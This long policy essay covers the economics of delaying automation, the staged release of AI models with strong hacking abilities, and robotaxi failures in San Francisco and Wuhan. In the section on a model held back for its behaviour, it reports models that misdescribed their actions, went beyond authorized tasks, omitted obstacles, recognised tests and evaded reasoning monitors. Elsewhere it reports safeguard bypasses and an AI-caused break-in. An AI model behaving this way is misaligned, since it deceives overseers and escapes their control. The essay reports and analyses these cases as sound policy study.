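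The proof also assumes that the firm is never more cautious than society. A cap does not help when a developer holds back a useful medical tool because it fears lawsuits. The regulator must also be able to measure scale. It could count the robots in use, but even counting would be difficult for a model that anyone can copy.

### What delay gives up

If AI permanently raised economic growth from 2% to 3% a year, each year of delay would leave incomes about 1% lower in every later year. That loss would easily outweigh the 0.20% gain that Beraja and Zorzi find from slower automation. The tax they study delays automation without changing the level it eventually reaches, so their result doesn't justify delaying a lasting rise in growth.

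Even a short delay can cause permanent losses. Suppose the million machines in the pricing example would also prevent 3,000 deaths a year once they were all in use. Rolling them out gradually over five years would prevent only half as many deaths in that period as deploying them all at once, so 7,500 more people would die. At $10 million a life, this loss cancels the $75 billion saving, and no later policy can compensate the people who died. A similar calculation is central to the argument about driverless cars.

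The people who would benefit first are often those who now have no access to the service at all. A machine that reads scans in a town without a radiologist puts nobody there out of work, so delaying it there protects no one and leaves patients without a diagnosis. If the developer delayed the machine everywhere to protect hospital staff in other places, that town would have to wait too. This is a good reason to limit deployment for particular uses and places rather than everywhere.

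Adoption may also be too slow without intervention. In *Gradual learning from incremental actions*, Laiho, Murto and Salmi (2025) study people deciding when to take an irreversible step, such as adopting a new technology. Early adopters produce information that helps everyone else, but they ignore that benefit when deciding when to adopt, and each has some reason to let others go first. Lehr and Restrepo leave out this kind of learning, and say that their tax should come on top of whatever subsidy would correct for it. If the subsidy should be larger than the tax, the government should speed up adoption.

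Finally, a temporary restriction may become permanent. *The negative feedback loop that could 'doom' AI* says, for example, that the drawbacks of the US environmental review law that took effect in 1970 were obvious almost from the start, yet Congress did little to improve the law for decades. In 1990, Colombia's government planned to open the country to trade gradually, but it cut tariffs within two years, partly because it feared that opponents would stop a slower reform halfway. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that a gradual reform would have been better, assuming that the government finished it. The case for a temporary tax on robots depends instead on the government letting the tax end.

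### Paying people instead of waiting

The alternative to delay is to deploy the machines at once and support the people who lose their jobs. In the pricing example, replacing all their wages would cost $125 billion, while employers would save only $50 billion. The $75 billion difference is the cost of using machines for work that idle people could have done. Income support can shift that cost but can't remove it. If each machine instead produced $40,000 a year more than the worker it replaced, employers would gain $150 billion, enough to replace every lost wage with $25 billion left over, and delay would be wasteful.

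If the problem is that displaced workers can't borrow, giving them money solves it. Beraja and Zorzi, like Lehr and Restrepo, accept that a government able to send the right payments to the right people would have no reason to tax automation, but they doubt that governments can do this. It is hard to distinguish people who lost work to a machine from those who lost it for another reason. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that the US programme for workers displaced by trade paid out less than one extra cent for every dollar of earnings lost to trade. Programmes open to everybody reach more people, but they also weaken the incentive to work among people whom automation never affected.

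Compensating displaced workers would also be expensive. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that wage supplements would have to give the average displaced worker $19,116 to match the benefit of their automation tax, or about $1.1 trillion in total. Congress budgeted $551 million for the trade programme in 2022, equivalent to $27.6 billion if it continued indefinitely. This comparison makes compensation look worse than it is, because the payments benefit the workers who receive them. The loss to society comes from the harm done by the taxes that fund the payments, and slowing automation also harms other workers. A legislature would still have to approve the full $1.1 trillion.

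Compensation also relies on benefit offices, which may not be ready, as in the United States in 2020. Beraja and Zorzi suggest requiring firms that automate to pay severance, or charging them higher payroll taxes after layoffs. Employers pay severance directly to workers, which avoids delays at benefit offices, but it doesn't help a graduate whom the firm never hired.

### What a government can do and what a firm can do alone

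The findings about displaced workers mostly support action by governments. A packer's wage depends on total robot sales, so one maker's restraint does little if warehouses can buy from another. One firm's restraint would also do little to stop the loop of layoffs and falling sales that Chen describes, and no firm has much reason to hold back because its own layoffs lose it few customers. A government can tax every maker's machines equally. It could also start by reducing existing subsidies, as South Korea did when it cut tax credits for automation. Beraja and Zorzi stress that their results don't necessarily call for a net tax.

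A firm has better grounds for acting alone when it knows something that outsiders don't. Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap leaves it free to deploy more slowly, and if it finds a danger in its own tests, it may be the only one able to act in time. It also has better grounds while it is the only maker of a product, because its sales then account for all of that product's deployment.

A developer may also have selfish reasons to wait. In *Real Option AI*, Buhai (2025) models AI release dates as options held by a company. Long quiet periods, frequent reversible patches and rarer hard-to-reverse changes can all be profitable. But the option to wait can be worth much less to the company than to society. In the earlier table, suppose the developer collects a tenth of the benefits and, if the product is harmful, goes bankrupt after losing at most $2 billion. An irreversible launch is worth $4 billion to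 it on average, and waiting a year to find out whether the product is harmful is worth $4.5 billion. Waiting therefore gains the developer only $0.5 billion, compared with $35 billion for society, so even a modest loss of business to a rival would persuade it to launch. Making developers pay for more of the harm would narrow that gap.

Even a developer with rivals can take some useful steps without a law. It can announce a release date well in advance, so workers have time to save and retrain, and require business customers to give notice or severance before they replace staff. Beraja and Zorzi also say that firms would be less likely to automate too fast if workers had seats in the boardroom.

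## Holding back or staging the release of AI models

A developer slowing the release of an AI model has to choose what to withhold, who gets access first, what other people need to do during the delay, and what will end it. Companies have made these choices differently. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version to the largest. In 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to selected defenders before it made such models generally available. Later that year OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra to most of its paying customers but trained it to refuse advanced computer-security work.

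### What to withhold

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages in 2019, from the smallest version to the largest. The version with 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns during training, came out in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company feared that people would use the model to produce disinformation and spam. In *Claude Mythos*, the AI blogger thezvi describes the delay as a general precaution, taken because OpenAI did not know what effect generating text on demand would have.

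Releasing a model in stages, from smallest to largest, has two weaknesses. If a harm appears only once the text is convincing enough, nobody will see it until the large version is out. OpenAI also could not undo any of its releases, because people could download each version and keep it. Although each release was a small decision, it was not correctable by Collingridge's standard.

In thezvi's view, GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but the concern was reasonable at the time. That seems fair, because precautions against unknown dangers often prove unnecessary. But the GPT-2 episode made later warnings easier to dismiss. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that society adjusted to much stronger language models. It finds "elements of a publicity stunt" in Anthropic's caution too, but accepts that the caution may be justified.

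Anthropic's fear was more specific. Mythos Preview could find unrepaired flaws and build working attacks from them, so anyone with access might have been able to break into widely used software. At first, outsiders mostly had to take the company's word for this. Since then, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has said the model's gain in cyber ability is among the largest it has observed. The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and also found a major advance in building attacks. Anthropic withheld the whole model from the public. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports Amodei's account that the company had Mythos-class models in February and made them generally available in June.

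OpenAI withheld some functions of GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability in the company's safety framework. The Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* reports that the public version refuses advanced security tasks, such as writing a working demonstration of an attack. OpenAI plans to give vetted security specialists a less restricted version through a programme named Daybreak, so they can confirm flaws, study malicious software and develop ways to detect attacks. It also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

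Withholding one function of a model deprives the public of much less than withholding the whole model. An accountant who wants help with a spreadsheet loses nothing when Astra refuses to write a cyberattack. But the method relies on the refusals working every time. Attackers and defenders also often ask for the same thing, so a strict filter hinders people who fix software.

A developer could also decide never to release its strongest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes a debate at both companies about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The models responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face were unreleased, which supports this point. A permanent hold would spare courts and job centres the effects of general use,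 but it would not protect anyone from a model that escapes its developer's control during a test.

### Who gets it first

Anthropic chose about 50 organisations for Project Glasswing, which it announced in early April 2026. These organisations maintain software that many others depend on, so one repair could protect every customer who installed it. On 2 June it added about 150 more, in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access.

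Choosing partners by how many people depend on them makes sense when access is scarce, but it leaves almost everyone out. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. A small hospital outside the programme could only wait for its suppliers to send repairs, and would still need staff to install them. The new partners had at most four weeks' head start, because they joined in June, the month of the general release.

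Giving more partners access protects more software but also gives outsiders more ways to get in. The opinion blog techtrenches.dev says that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Even one such group matters, because the restriction is meant to keep attackers out.

OpenAI released Astra in a simpler order. Some cybersecurity customers got the model on 3 September, and other paying customers were to follow, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. Users of the free version and the cheapest paid plan did not get access. The Next Web (2026) reports a gap of days between the early organisations and most paying users. That may be long enough to catch a technical fault, but it is too short for a security team to repair much software or for a labour ministry to do anything useful. Any extra time for defenders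 has to come from the withheld functions and from Daybreak.

### What defenders have to do in the meantime

Finding a software flaw protects people only after someone confirms that it is real, tells the maintainers, writes a fix and gets users to install it. To leave time for these steps, researchers customarily wait 90 days before they publish a flaw, or about 45 days after a fix becomes available.

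Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the project's partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in roughly the first month. Several partners said they were finding flaws over ten times faster than before. The update gives no total for the partners' repairs, but some partners were keeping up. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Business customers using a different Anthropic tool, which runs on a weaker public model, repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

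The repair of open-source software went much more slowly. Anyone can use this software, and volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview and published how far the serious flaws had got:

| Serious flaws in open-source software, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, mostly at outside security firms | 1,752 |
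| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some that nobody had checked | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

Maintainers had repaired about 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic gives good reasons for the low figure. Most of the 90 days were still left, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But it also admits that its reports were adding to an overloaded system. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to repair, and some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly.

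Maintainers face the same kind of backlog as the benefit officers in a stress test. Anthropic expected its scans to yield nearly 3,900 flaws that people would confirm as serious. If maintainers made all 75 repairs in the six or seven weeks after the project's launch, they averaged about a dozen a week. At ten times that rate, 3,900 repairs would still take more than seven months, longer than the entire four-month wait for general release.

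Giving Mythos Preview to more people who only look for flaws would lengthen the queue of flaws waiting to be repaired. Early access helps most when it goes to people who can write repairs, or comes with money and staff for those who must write them. Anthropic seems to agree, since it said in June that it would shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. Many partners were already using the model to write repairs and to check new code before release.

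### How long the head start lasts

Holding back a model delays attackers only until they can get a similar one elsewhere. Open-weight models matter most here because their developers publish the weights, the files that hold everything a model has learned. Anyone can download them, remove the safeguards and run the model in private, and the developer can't monitor or withdraw those copies.

In July 2026 the UK institute compared open-weight models with the strongest closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the open-weight models are four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute tested models on 70 short security tasks and on long attacks against simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai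 released in June, did about as well as a closed model from February. On the simulated networks, it matched a closed model from November 2025. The institute treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests, and real networks have active defenders.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which also matches the model's cyber abilities to those of the February model. Open models vary, though. Another Chinese model, Kimi K3, performed significantly below the newest frontier models in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Defenders have to plan for the best open model, since attackers can choose which one to download.

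Open models can also make an existing ability much cheaper to use. AISI compared DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, with a closed model from five months earlier on tasks that both always solved. The closed model cost $12.50 per task and the open one $0.28. A criminal who could not afford to scan a thousand targets with the older model might be able to with the newer one.

AISI warned that its estimate did not show whether open models would soon match the jump that Mythos Preview had made. By late September, Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 had come close. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers concluded on 29 September that models like Mythos Preview had "now arrived". On 2 June the company had expected many other developers to have such models within 6 to 12 months, and the first open one took less than four.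 Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in stressing the danger of open models. But CAISI, in its own assessment published on 17 September, also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that only selected security partners could use the model at first, in controlled environments. An AI governance researcher told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety in public as a reason for delaying open weights. The company also added filters and monitoring, and trained the model to refuse malicious requests. The weights were public within about five weeks. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques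 failed against Anthropic's own protected models.

Closed rivals caught up sooner. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) describes a test by the UK institute in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack in three of ten runs. Within a month of the Mythos announcement, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten, though the difference means little with so few runs. A closed rival can still refuse to help attackers, so it doesn't end the head start the way an open model does. But defenders then depend on both companies keeping their safeguards strong, and a restriction by either one protects less.

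The time defenders have is therefore

time for repairs = date when an unprotected equivalent appears − date when defenders get access

Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and an open equivalent appears in August. If defenders get access in March and need six months to find flaws, repair them and install the repairs, they finish a month too late. Giving them access in February would provide the extra month. Postponing general release from June to December would not, because it changes neither when defenders start nor when the open model appears.

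Keeping a model from the public could also delay the date when open models catch up, if their developers learn from released products. They might do this through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. AISI measured how far open models lag but not why, so we can't yet tell from its figures how much time a developer gains this way.

### What a four-month wait cost Anthropic

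Amodei defended the wait in a post on 21 October replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Constantin reports that Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026) reports that he also said the wait gave many companies time to act before AI with strong hacking abilities arrived.

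Outsiders cannot check the size of that sacrifice because it depends on when rivals finished training their models, which companies rarely publish. GPT-5.5's results suggest that Anthropic led in cyber abilities by a few months at most, so a four-month hold could easily have used up that lead. Anthropic still got some benefit from using the model itself and from close contact with 200 important organisations.

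The critic at techtrenches.dev argues that warnings like these tend to come near product launches and financing. He admits he can't prove that anybody planned the timing, and the companies launch products so often that some overlap is likely anyway. His complaint that the developer alone decides when a delay ends is harder to answer. He repeats it about Anthropic's November delay to its next training run.

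### What should end a restriction

Anthropic said it would not make the model generally available until it had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing it. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built them. By Amodei's account, Anthropic made the model generally available before the end of that month, with stronger safeguards. The work may have been nearly finished on 2 June, but an outsider who had read only that announcement would have expected a longer wait. The announcement also did not specify a test result that would show when the safeguards were strong enough.

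That condition concerns the product, not society's readiness, although Anthropic had justified early access by the need to repair software. If the safeguards hold, a general release gives attackers little new help, so there is no reason to keep the model from everyone else until volunteers have repaired thousands of flaws. Those flaws still matter, because someone with an unprotected model can find them too. A developer therefore needs one condition for releasing the model and another for ending its extra help to defenders.

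Before the release, the developer could let outside testers try to defeat the safeguards. A single success would not have to block the release, but the developer would need to publish beforehand how many successes, and how severe, it would accept. The help to defenders should continue until the number of serious flaws without a repair is falling and most users have installed the available repairs. Installations need to be counted as well as repairs because a patch does not protect a hospital that hasn't installed it.

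A restriction also needs a review date, in case neither condition is ever met. If an open model of equal ability appears first, withholding a model with safeguards prevents much less harm than before, while honest users still go without it. That is a reason to review the restriction, but not to remove the model's safeguards. The developer also does not always make the final decision about access. For example, the US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

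### A model held back for its own behaviour

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and it tended to go beyond its authorized task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and telling users about its work.

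No institution could have been ready for this model in any useful sense. A company that uses an AI agent can train its staff and buy better security software, but it still needs the agent to report its actions truthfully.

The earlier GPT-6 Astra had done well on the same point. OpenAI based a test on the Hugging Face break-in to see whether a model would overstep its limits when its task was hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without safeguards, did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. A more capable update can therefore behave worse, so a developer has to repeat its safety tests for each version.

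OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* is mostly about better documents, higher benchmark scores and lower prices. The system card, a developer's account of a model's tests and risks, is more relevant here.

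thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes it at length. On most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend, GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Poor reporting was one of the two faults for which OpenAI had held back 6.1. Since the card compares 6.2 with GPT-6, it doesn't show how much better 6.2 is than the shelved model.

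There is also reason to trust the good results less, because GPT-6.2 showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the developer can learn little from a good score about how it will behave in real use. OpenAI's delay produced a model it was willing to sell, but it is less certain that the delay fixed the fault.

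### How staging fails

A staged release can fail at any choice the developer makes, and outsiders could look for signs of most of these failures.

| How staging fails | Sign of it |
|---|---|
| The steps are too short for anyone to learn from them | The developer fixes the date of the next step before it has results from the last |
| Early users differ from later ones | Problems appear after wider release that no early user had reported |
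| Early users find problems faster than anyone can repair them | The list of unrepaired flaws grows, and maintainers ask for fewer reports |
| Attackers get in early | Somebody outside the approved list uses the model |
| Another developer releases an equivalent without safeguards | Independent testers find similar abilities in a model that anyone can download |
| The withheld function is still within reach | Testers get the public version to do work it should refuse |
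| The developer lowers its standard to meet a launch date | It releases the model without publishing the result it had said it needed |
| A temporary restriction becomes permanent | The review date passes and the list of approved users stops growing |

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing Project Glasswing's early figures, which showed the repair problem within two months. A lowered standard is the hardest failure to spot, because outsiders can't compare a result with a standard they have never seen.

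Some of these failures call for opposite responses. If the steps are too short, the developer should wait longer before the next one. If an equivalent open model has appeared, waiting longer achieves little, and the developer should immediately get its tools to more defenders. When maintainers can't keep up, the developer should send them the worst flaws first, along with proposed repairs, and hold the rest back until they have time. It can't hold those flaws back for long, though, with an open model only four to seven months behind.

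## Slowing robots and driverless vehicles

Unlike an AI model, a robot or driverless vehicle works in a particular place and relies on local services. When a robotaxi (a self-driving taxi) stalls in an intersection, a police officer may move it instead of a company employee.

### Limits on numbers, hours, areas and tasks

In August 2023, after a driverless car run by Cruise collided with a fire engine in San Francisco, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had Cruise halve its fleet there, to at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. The DMV also controls where robotaxis operate. In November 2025, it approved the current operating area of Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, as a Waymo regulatory filing shows.

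A factory can also limit the tasks it gives robots. Hyundai plans to introduce Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, at its plant in the US state of Georgia. According to the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026), Atlas will sort parts from 2028 and try assembling them from about 2030.

The right limit depends on who lacks the capacity to adapt. Night-only service keeps robotaxis out of rush-hour traffic but doesn't help taxi drivers who work at night. Starting in one district lets a city train that district's fire crews first. A factory can limit robots to sorting parts at first and retrain its sorters before robots start on assembly.

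Regulators can check limits on fleet size by counting vehicles, and a company can call its cars back to the depot, whereas it can't recall an AI model that people have already downloaded. But limiting the number of cars doesn't limit how fast their behaviour changes, because one software update can alter every car overnight. An update can repair a fault across the fleet, but it can also give every car the same new fault.

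### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo has published more about its release decisions than most developers. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), who work at the company, list the twelve criteria it uses before it changes the software, moves into a new area or introduces a new vehicle. They fall into five groups:

| What Waymo wants to know | Criteria |
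|---|---|
| Does the car avoid crashes? | Collision avoidance tests; predicted collision risk; behaviour around pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable people; risk of the most severe crashes |
| Does it obey traffic rules? | Compliance with the rules of the road |
| Does it get in the way? | "Impeded progress" |
| Has Waymo found and dealt with its faults? | System safety; cybersecurity; verification of requirements; worst-case estimates for software bugs; risk management |
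| Would Waymo notice new problems after launch? | Monitoring in the field |

Waymo predicts collision risk by combining real collisions and near misses with simulations of what could have happened. It then compares the expected collision rate per million miles with that of human drivers. It tests collision avoidance by putting the software through situations that other road users create and comparing its performance with that of a modeled sober, attentive driver.

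Each criterion has an owner who writes a report on the new release. A committee of senior managers reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, and Waymo's Safety Board decides whether to approve the release. The board can approve it with conditions. It sets the maximum mileage for the fleet, divides the mileage between cities, decides which conditions the cars may drive in (excluding dense fog, for example) and plans how gradually the software will reach the fleet. Developers of AI models stage their releases in a similar way, but Waymo has the advantage that it can withdraw every copy of its software.

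Only the "impeded progress" criterion deals directly with trouble the cars cause for the rest of the city. Waymo compares how often and how long its cars stop improperly with target rates, and separately counts the cars it has to send someone to retrieve. It also reviews whether its own operations and incident teams can support a release. None of the criteria covers whether a fire department could cope with the fleet or even reach the company by phone. Everyone who approves a release or checks the process works for Waymo, and Favarò and colleagues leave out the targets, so outsiders can't tell what result would stop a launch.

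In *Safe to Deploy* (2025), Waymo points out that the industry has no agreed way to show that a driverless car is ready, and offers its own method as a model. The method concentrates on the vehicle, which is reasonable because that is what Waymo can test and repair. Regulators who adopted it unchanged would still need a separate test of whether the city is ready. A target rate can also hide the worst case, since a hundred cars stalling on the same evening can block an entire district, while the same number spread over a year would be a nuisance.

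### Cruise after October 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October. It said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had not at first shown it video of the car dragging the woman. Cruise disputed this. Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless service in every other city.

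The software was not ready for this collision and treated it as one after which the car should clear the road. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November to change this, but repairing its relationship with regulators took much longer. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards officials. In 2024 Cruise returned to a few cities with human drivers behind the wheel. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, and Cruise never resumed driverless rides for the public.

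This delay was about both an unsafe product and whether the regulator could believe the company. A regulator that relies on a developer for video and crash data can't judge a repair if it doubts that data. So a developer has a practical reason to hand over everything at the start, even if it believes the fault is easy to fix.

### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to cross. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars blocked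 traffic while they waited.

Waymo stopped the service itself, though not quickly. Mass Transit (2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, at 5:46 p.m. that a Waymo car was keeping a fire truck from an active fire. The article says that the company paused service at 6 p.m., while Mission Local (2025) quotes a spokesperson announcing the suspension shortly after 7 p.m. At 8:24 p.m. Mawakana texted Lurie that the reported locations were clear and apologised that nobody had told him earlier. The cars were back on the road on Sunday afternoon.

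At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo disclosed that about 70 dispatchers were on duty at any one time to help its cars worldwide. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* also reports 63 known cases of cars stopped in intersections during the power cut. With 7,000 successful crossings, the failure rate was below 1%. The true rate may be higher, because Waymo called the number of stalled cars a trade secret and refused to give it to a state regulator, according to SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026).

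A simple calculation shows how a low failure rate can still overwhelm a company's staff. Suppose that in a blackout each car drives for four minutes between requests, and a dispatcher takes one minute to answer. Each car then needs a dispatcher for one minute in every five. The largest fleet the dispatchers can support without a queue is

dispatchers × (driving time between requests + time per answer) / time per answer

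With 70 dispatchers, this comes to 70 × 5 / 1, or 350 cars, even if no car elsewhere in the world needs help. With 400 cars, about 50 are waiting for a dispatcher at any moment, and each waits about 43 seconds. Doubling the fleet to 800 leaves about 450 cars waiting, nine times as many, and each waits more than six minutes. On a normal day, if a car asks for help once every 100 minutes of driving, the same 70 dispatchers can support about 7,000 cars. A company could therefore seem well staffed all year and still have far too few dispatchers in a blackout.

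These timings are invented, but a regulator could ask for the real ones and use them to set the size of a city's fleet. The company could then qualify for a larger fleet by hiring dispatchers or by making its cars request confirmation less often. Waymo chose the second option. It wrote that it had set up the confirmations out of caution early in its deployment and was now sending the whole fleet an update with more information about power cuts. It also promised better emergency plans and more training for firefighters and police.

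Some of the burden had already fallen on the city. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency department, testified that police had to help clear Waymo cars from at least four intersections. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* also reports her saying that one of her staff spent almost an hour on hold with the company. The analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Somebody may have to move the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the remote staff deal with each car separately.

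Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, blames regulation. He told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a phone signal, but the rules required a connection. He thinks less human interference would make robotaxis safer. Regulation may explain the cars that lost contact, but not the backlog, which Waymo says came from a precaution it had chosen and not updated as its fleet grew.

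Waymo resumed service about a day after suspending it, once the emergency had eased. Its fleet-wide update was still under way when it published its explanation two days later. In July 2026 its cars contributed to gridlock during the city's Independence Day celebrations. Lurie then asked the state for new standards for robotaxis at major events and in emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). A city supervisor had already proposed fines for companies whose cars obstruct emergency crews (ABC7 San Francisco, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026). The police now help Waymo for free, which reduces its incentive to spend on its own dispatchers and recovery crews. Fines would increase that incentive.

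### Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis belonging to the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped on the streets of Wuhan. One passenger pressed the emergency button repeatedly, but the system hung up, and the passenger had to ring customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网. The next day Baidu's customer service confirmed that the company had suspended rides across the city. The service stayed closed while local officials investigated, and it is unclear whether Baidu first suspended it by choice or on their orders.

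The national government reacted much more broadly than California had. In early April, three agencies met officials from cities with robotaxis and told them to review safety. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, says that China also stopped issuing new permits. Companies could keep their existing services running but couldn't add cars, start new trials or expand to other cities. A fault in Baidu's system therefore kept its rivals Pony AI and WeRide from growing too.

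Accounts of the damage differ. Infobae's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026) carries a news agency report that there were no crashes or injuries. An article in 凤凰网 two weeks earlier describes several rear-end collisions and a passenger stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours. It also says the cars lost contact with Baidu's remote computers and, as a precaution, stopped where they were. Police had given only a system fault as the cause.

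If the loss of contact was the cause, the fault resembled Waymo's. Stopping is usually sensible when one car can't determine how to proceed, but a hundred cars stopping on main roads creates a hazard. A draft national standard completed in June would require a car to handle a lost connection with its own equipment rather than rely on remote staff.

The industry review ended in late June, and permitting resumed in some cities in July, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). Residents saw Baidu's cars in Wuhan from early July, some with safety drivers inside. By 3 August people could order rides in three districts. FintecDaily (2026) reports that these districts are away from the busiest parts of the city, and that users in one of them waited a long time without getting a car.

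Restarting in quieter districts is a sensible way to limit where the cars operate. But the city's transport bureau promised in April to publish its findings, and by early September Baidu had still not disclosed the cause of the stoppage or what it had repaired. Other cities with robotaxis can't check whether their own fleets have the same weakness. The public has learned less from the Wuhan stoppage than from Waymo's published account of the San Francisco blackout.

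### RAND's case against waiting

Stopping a robotaxi service can also put people at risk, because its passengers may instead travel with a human driver who is more likely to crash. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves make this argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a report from the research institute RAND. They compare allowing driverless cars once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They ran the comparison for hundreds of possible futures, varying how quickly the cars spread and improved.

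In the short term, allowing the cars early saved more lives in nearly all of these futures, sometimes hundreds of thousands more. In the long term it saved more in all of them, in many cases over half a million more. This is because each trip that moves to a slightly safer car lowers deaths a little, and cars already on the road can improve with experience.

That conclusion depends heavily on how an early launch affects later use. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. Suppose that for ten years, cars that are 10% safer do 10% of the driving. They save 40,000 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 400 lives a year, and 4,000 over the decade. If cars that are 90% safer then take over half of all driving, they save 18,000 lives a year. An early launch that brings this change forward by a year saves another 18,000 people. But if an early disaster turns the public against driverless cars and delays the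 change by a year, 18,000 more people die. A 22% chance of such a delay would cancel the 4,000 lives saved in the first decade.

Setbacks vary in how far they spread. Cruise's crash eventually shut the company down, but Waymo kept operating in San Francisco. The Wuhan stoppage prevented every Chinese robotaxi company from expanding for about three months. With so few robotaxis on the road, a freeze of that length probably led to few extra deaths, but it would lead to many more if robotaxis did half the country's driving.

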